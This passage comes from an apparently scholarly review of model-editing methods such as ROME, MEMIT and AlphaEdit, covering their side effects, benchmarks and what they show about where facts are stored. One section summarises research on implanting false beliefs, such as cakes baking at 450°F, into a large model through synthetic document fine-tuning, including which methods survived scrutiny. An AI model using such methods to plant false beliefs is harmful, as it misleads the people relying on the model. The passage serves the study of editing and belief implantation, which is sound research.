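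|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.6 → 96.4 | 30.4 → 49.4 | 11.9 → 27.8 |
| | MEMIT | 95.5 → 93.2 | 38.0 → 47.4 | 25.8 → 34.7 |
| Llama 3 | ROME | 99.5 → 96.9 | 52.2 → 58.5 | 29.4 → 47.7 |
| | MEMIT | 99.5 → 98.9 | 30.6 → 45.6 | 17.4 → 35.4 |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 98.8 → 96.1 | 8.8 → 35.0 | 15.1 → 34.9 |
| | MEMIT | 90.5 → 89.2 | 16.2 → 18.5 | 35.2 → 45.5 |

SADR improves every score for unrelated questions and lowers paraphrase scores by at most 3.2 points in this table. The paraphrase score understates the decline, however, because it depends only on which of two answers is more probable. On GPT-J with ROME, SADR lowers the average probability of the edited object on paraphrases from 77% to 54%.

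With SADR, edited models still score well below unedited ones. For ROME, SADR recovers 50% to 60% of the loss on Distract Neighborhood, but only 25% to 30% of the loss on Relation. On Llama 3, the Relation score remains 45 points below its value before editing. Wang and colleagues suggest that edits may also erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject, which limiting attention would not restore.

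Zhang and colleagues tried a different remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), which trains the new value so that the edited model behaves like an unedited model given the new fact in its prompt. With ROME on GPT-J, LTI scores 49.7% on EVOKE's version of CounterFact+ and 28.4% on questions about the subject's other properties. These scores are nearly the same as SADR's on the corresponding tests, although the datasets differ.

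In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues added five other facts about the subject to MEMIT's optimisation, and results improved on all four of their tests for side effects. Results got worse when they added paraphrases of the edited fact instead. To avoid side effects, the editor apparently needs examples of when not to produce the new answer.

Ye and colleagues blame the high learning rate, 0.5, that ROME and MEMIT use to search for the new value and that most later methods copied. On Llama 3.1, this rate produces vectors far longer than normal ones, and capping their length does not bring them back into the normal range. Lowering the rate to 0.01 does, and MEMIT with only this change beat MEMIT with LTI on every measure they compared. Wang and colleagues had also varied ROME's learning rate, on GPT-J, and found that SADR gave a better balance between success and specificity,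 but they tested no rate below 0.05. Nobody appears to have compared SADR with a rate of 0.01.

### Whether edits need the extra attention

SADR treats most of the extra attention as surplus. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that extra attention is how ROME and MEMIT edits work.

They trained a mask that sets some entries of the edited weight matrix to zero. The training rewarded masks that ranked the original answer above the edited one again, zeroed few entries and kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. For ROME, they trained a single mask on 3,000 edits, then tested it on 1,700 new ones.

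The masks reversed between 68% and 82% of edits that were not used in training, depending on the method and the model (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 7B). They removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the masked layer. The ROME mask for GPT-2 XL also reversed 77% of edits to kinds of relation that were not in its training data. An edit that had erased the old fact should be harder to reverse, so Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts without overwriting them.

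To see what the mask did, they measured how much each layer's attention and MLP modules contributed to the answer's logit. In edited models, attention's contribution rose sharply in later layers. The mask removed most of this rise, while the later MLPs' contributions changed much less. When they made new ROME edits with the mask in place, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They took this as proof that edits need the extra attention.

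The blocking experiment does not fully support this conclusion. With the mask applied, 38% of edits still succeeded, and the mask acts on MLP weights, so it changes attention only indirectly. It also sets whole weights to zero, which removes their original values as well as the edit. On GPT-2 XL, the edits had changed the masked weights by only about a tenth as much as the average edited weight, so much of what the mask removes was already in the original model. Removing a tenth of a layer's weights might make editing fail for reasons unrelated to attention. A random mask of the same size would be a useful control, but Holmov and colleagues compare the result only with unmasked editing.

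SADR is better evidence on this point because it acts directly on attention. With SADR, 99.8% of ROME edits to GPT-J still put the edited object ahead on the edit prompt, at an average probability of 99%. But SADR only discourages attention heads from exceeding the unedited model's maximum, so an edit can still use much extra attention below that level.

The results of a smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues fall between the two positions. They made 100 ROME edits to a GPT-2 model while preventing the optimiser from improving v\* through its effect on attention weights. The optimiser could still improve what the attention heads read at the subject, but any increase in their attention to it would be incidental. About half of the edits still gave the edited object a probability above 95%. For those facts, the Distract Neighborhood score rose from 16% with normal ROME to 40%, compared with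 56% for the unedited model. Among the other half, only 71% put the edited object ahead, compared with 98% under normal ROME.

Some facts seem to need the extra attention and others do not, but ROME adds it in both cases because nothing in its loss discourages it. The two claims are compatible if edits need some extra attention but add much more than that. A more direct test would restore the unedited attention weights on the edit prompt and check whether the model still gives the new answer. Wang and colleagues restored the weights only on the prompts for side effects.

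### Faulty code and newer editors

Some of ROME's bad record has a more mundane explanation. Researchers who made many edits in a row found that a single edit could occasionally wreck a model, leaving it to repeat one word over and over. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced this collapse to a mistake in the original code. In two places where ROME's formula calls for the averaged key k\*, the code used a second key, k°, taken from the edit prompt without a prefix:

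W' = W + (v\* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk°)

The correct formula divides by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which is always positive, but the code divides by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k°, which can come close to zero when the two keys differ, making the update enormous. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) links these cases to subjects that are the first token of the input. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral did not collapse on the same edits because their inputs begin with an extra token. Removing that token made these models collapse as well.

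The corrected version, r-ROME, uses k\* throughout. Across 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, it raised NS from 75.8% to 80.6%, but on GPT-2 XL only from 75.8% to 76.4%. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, 97.9% of r-ROME's edits still held, compared with 62.4% with the original code. Gupta and colleagues scored specificity only with the ordinary neighbourhood prompts.

The mistake is unlikely to explain most of the CounterFact+ result. Multiplying the faulty W' by k° gives exactly v\*, because the fraction cancels. A CounterFact+ prompt begins with the edit prompt, so its subject produces exactly k°, and the faulty code retrieves the intended value. The mistake can enlarge the changes for other keys, which fits the improvement in NS. MEMIT does not use this denominator and fails the same tests. Llama 3 avoids the collapse, yet its Relation score still drops by 63 points after a ROME edit.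 However, ROME does much less harm on Distract Neighborhood in the Llama models than in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, so the mistake may have contributed to the harm on that test.

Running r-ROME on CounterFact+ would show how much, but a search of the literature found no such test, nor one for AlphaEdit, a well-known successor to MEMIT that restricts each update to protect existing knowledge. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) reports an NS of about 75.5% on GPT-J, against 83.4% before editing, again with prompts that do not mention the edit. There is little reason to expect AlphaEdit to do well on the harder tests, because protecting the outputs for other subjects does not stop the model from producing the new value wherever the edited subject's name appears. Ye and colleagues also list AlphaEdit among the methods that inherited the high learning rate.

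Wang and colleagues tested PMET, a refinement of MEMIT, on these prompts with GPT-J. It scored 39.8% on Distract Neighborhood and 27.7% on Relation. WISE, a 2024 method that keeps edits in a separate memory and uses a gate to decide when to consult it, scored 5.9% and 25.2%. The failure therefore extends beyond methods that locate a fact and rewrite the weights there. *REACT* (2025) also evaluates its editor on EVOKE, so at least some developers now test with the edit in the prompt.

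## What the finding means for editing based on interpretability

Meng and colleagues used ROME both to edit facts and to test their account of how GPT models recall them. If rewriting the MLP that causal tracing pointed to changed a fact cleanly, the account was probably right. This argument combines three claims:

- The model recalls the fact at this place.
- Changing the weights at this place changes the answer.
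- The change replaces that fact and leaves everything else alone.

The CounterFact+ results directly contradict only the claim that an edit replaces one fact and leaves others unchanged. If a model edited to give English as Darrieux's native language also gives English as Montesquieu's because the prompt mentioned Darrieux, the edit changed more than a fact about Darrieux. The results do not weaken the claim that changing the weights changes the answer. If anything, the edits affect too much, since the new answer also appears in response to other questions.

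The spill is consistent with the ROME paper's account of how information travels, since Wang, Tang and colleagues found that attention carries the new value from the subject to later text. But the spill doesn't show where the model stored the original fact, because an edit can add a strong new signal without changing the old one.

### Edits also work where tracing finds little

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing results for each fact separately. Meng and colleagues had compared only averages over many facts, which can hide mismatches for individual facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. Tracing placed many of the facts well away from layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

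An edit's score is the share of the possible increase in the edited object's probability that it achieved. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the strength of the tracing result was −0.13, so edits there tended to work slightly worse on facts that tracing linked more strongly to that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

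The experiment can't show that tracing is as useless as those last two figures make it look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. But the same high scores weaken the argument from editing to localisation. If an edit at layer 6 works whether or not the model stores the fact there, its success is no evidence that the fact is there.

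The result also held for methods and tasks that left more variation to explain. Hase and colleagues tested MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, and tried erasing or strengthening facts as well as replacing them. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance in edit success. They also designed a task to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing predicted success on that task, but only weakly.

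They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues similarly conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If the conjecture is right, a successful edit does not show which layer stored the fact.

Hase and colleagues do not dismiss causal tracing, which helped show the importance of the subject's last token. ROME does work better at that token than at others. In their view, tracing shows where the model's states carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene to change it. Their experiments used models no larger than GPT-J. They also measured specificity only with ordinary neighbourhood prompts, so they did not test whether tracing could help find a layer where edits have fewer side effects.

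Some evidence suggests that the choice of layer matters more for side effects than for success. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose which layers to change for each fact, then made 8,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. The edited model gave the new answer 83.6% of the time, compared with 80% to 81% when the layers were chosen at random. The gap was wider on unrelated questions, at 41.8% compared with 30% to 34%. (These figures are for the version of the network that matches the random baselines, although the paper's own comparison lists a different version beside them.) However, the network learned from the results of edits rather than from causal tracing, and the unrelated questions did not mention the edited subject.

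### Too narrow and too broad

ROME edits also fail to change some answers that they should change. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the edits often fail when the fact is queried in reverse and may not carry over to synonyms. Informal tests from 2022, mostly on GPT-2, give some examples. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but it answered a prompt that left out the tower's name by describing the Colosseum. An edit to where "cheese" comes from had no effect on "fromage", though it sometimes changed the answers for cheddar or feta. After an edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the model still answered French when the prompt identified her by one of her films instead of by name.

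These failures have the same cause as the spillover into unrelated prompts. ROME ties the new value to the subject's name rather than to the question, so an edit can fail to change some answers it should change and also alter answers it should leave alone.

The key for a subject's name also depends on the surrounding words. He et al. compared the keys GPT-J produced for the same subject in an edit prompt and in a rewording of it. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Edits at later layers also carried over to reworded questions much less often.

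The study by He and colleagues mainly concerns questions that need two facts. Suppose an edit makes a model treat the Eiffel Tower as the world's tallest building. The model should now answer "France" when asked which country the tallest building is in, but it may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead. He and colleagues counted correct answers before and after removing the edited object from the candidates. For ROME edits at layer 5, the count rose from 85 to 121. The edited object had therefore been blocking 30% of the answers the model could otherwise get right, compared with 3% for the unedited model.

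This is a form of the CounterFact+ failure in which the second question does depend on the edit. The model has the right answer available, but the edited object ranks above it. He et al. also found that the original answer was still among the ten most probable tokens after 46% of edits. This is further evidence against a clean replacement and agrees with the finding by Holmov et al. that edits suppress old facts without erasing them.

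In the same experiments, the better layer to edit depended on whether the edited fact was the first or second of the two steps, which qualifies the conclusion that edits work at almost any layer. When it was the first step, edits at layer 5 gave 28.3% correct answers and edits at layer 20 gave 3.3%. When it was the second, layer 20 did better, with 10.0% against 3.9%. The model seems to look up the first fact in earlier layers than the second, so an edit at a later layer can come too late to affect the first step. Single-fact questions like those in Hase and colleagues' experiments can't detect this.

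He and colleagues tried to solve the problem by writing the same fact into six layers at once. This raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, but it cut the ordinary Neighbourhood Score from 76.3% to 17.0%, meaning the edit affected prompts about related subjects much more often.

### Editing compared with training on documents

An edited model might give the new answer without using it the way it uses facts learned in training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false facts. It compared AlphaEdit with persuasive system prompts and with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on articles, textbooks and other texts written as if the fact were true.

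One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate bakeries' equipment budgets, without mentioning the temperature in either request. Models trained on the synthetic documents or given the system prompt usually applied the false fact in such tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit generally did not. When the researchers told the models to examine what they had learned, or had another model argue against the false facts, only those taught through synthetic documents mostly survived. Even those were fragile if, like the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, they contradicted basic knowledge.

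The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which edits single subject-relation-object facts. Slocum and colleagues described each false fact in several paragraphs, then broke the description into one-sentence edits for AlphaEdit. Ye and colleagues got much better results when they edited single facts and asked about their consequences in a chat format. AlphaEdit's poor results here may therefore be better evidence about implanting a whole story than about correcting one answer.

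The fine-tuning can also produce loud facts. The trained models brought up the implanted fact too readily in answers to unrelated queries unless Slocum and colleagues took two precautions. They put a tag at the start of every synthetic document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, 40,000 of each. Intrusion is therefore not limited to methods that rewrite a chosen place in the network. A likely common cause, suggested by Zhang and colleagues' experiments with MEMIT, is too few training examples where the new fact is irrelevant.

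### What ROME's authors did and did not claim

Meng and colleagues aimed to change the association between a subject and an object, not a whole concept, so ROME's failures with synonyms and reversed questions do not refute their paper. Their specificity test was stricter than the one it replaced, and they reported side effects that their scores had missed. However, they inferred too much from a good Neighbourhood Score.

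An edit can also be good evidence about a mechanism even if it isn't fit for a deployed model. When a change at the subject's last token alters an answer several words later, some information must travel from that token to the answer. But a single successful edit can't establish that the chosen location is special. Hase and colleagues' argument implies that this requires three further checks: whether edits work better where the localisation result is stronger, whether edits elsewhere can produce the same change in behaviour, and whether another location would work better.

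Some alignment researchers hoped they might one day find the part of a model that searches for ways to reach a goal, then change the goal. The gap between evidence and control matters for this more ambitious use of editing, and ROME offers little support for it yet. ROME's edits depend on a name that appears in the prompt, whereas an edit to a goal would need to hold across many situations that have no word in common, even when nobody mentions the goal. Tests like CounterFact+ would cover only a small part of what could go wrong. This does not rule out better methods, but changing a model's answer about where the Louvre is does not show that one is close.

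### How researchers test edits now

Some researchers, including those who use EVOKE, now put the edited fact in the prompt. But three papers from 2026 discussed here still use the original neighbourhood test on CounterFact: *HiEdit*, *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, and He and colleagues' study. These three papers don't show how common each test is across the field.

*Norm Anchors* also exposes a different weakness of the Neighbourhood Score (NS). After 20,877 successive MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the edited object a higher probability than the original on 51.0% of edit prompts, and its NS was 49.0%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model's preference between the two objects no longer depended on the prompt. Every record where it preferred the edited object would then count as a successful edit and as a failure on the neighbours. An NS near 50% therefore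 does not necessarily mean that half of the unrelated answers survived. On zsRE, where the model has to produce the right answer itself, specificity after a similar number of MEMIT edits was 0.2%.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the CounterFact+ results. The paper is highly critical of editing, but it reports that single edits have few side effects. With the corrected version of ROME, 92% to 96% of answers to unrelated questions passed across three models on QAEdit, the paper's new benchmark, under its more realistic test conditions.

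The scores are high because the questions are unrelated to the edits. For each edit, Yang and colleagues drew a random question from zsRE. One edit concerns the husband of the photographer Grete Stern, and its question asks when the clock tower in London was built. The more realistic conditions add only a generic instruction to answer the question. Neither version of the prompt mentions Stern, so neither triggers the edit. Meng and colleagues had already found this kind of test too insensitive in 2022. It does detect a model that has broken down completely. After 1,000 successive ROME edits, locality fell to about 5% or less on all three models.

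Yang and colleagues acknowledge that locality tests are too limited to capture all side effects, citing the CounterFact+ paper. Their own improvements are to tests of whether an edit succeeds. Earlier tests often fed the model the correct answer token by token and cut off its output at the length of that answer, which hid later mistakes. Without this help, the six methods they tried on Llama 2 corrected an average of 38.5% of the model's wrong answers, compared with the roughly 96% typical of earlier evaluations.

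Newer results labelled CounterFact+ may come from a different test. *Lifelong Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (Atri, Alaa and Hartvigsen, 2025) uses the name for a test from *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao and colleagues, 2023). That test measures portability, or whether an edit carries over to related questions that it should affect. Its CounterFact part includes 1,031 questions that require one further step of reasoning from the edited fact.

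On GPT-J, Atri and colleagues report portability scores of 28.4% for ROME and 28.8% for MEMIT, while Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues reported specificity scores of 33% and 40%. These scores are easy to confuse, but the two tests measure different things. The unedited model scores only 10.3% on portability, because it has not learned the new fact, but 63% on specificity, higher than any edited model.
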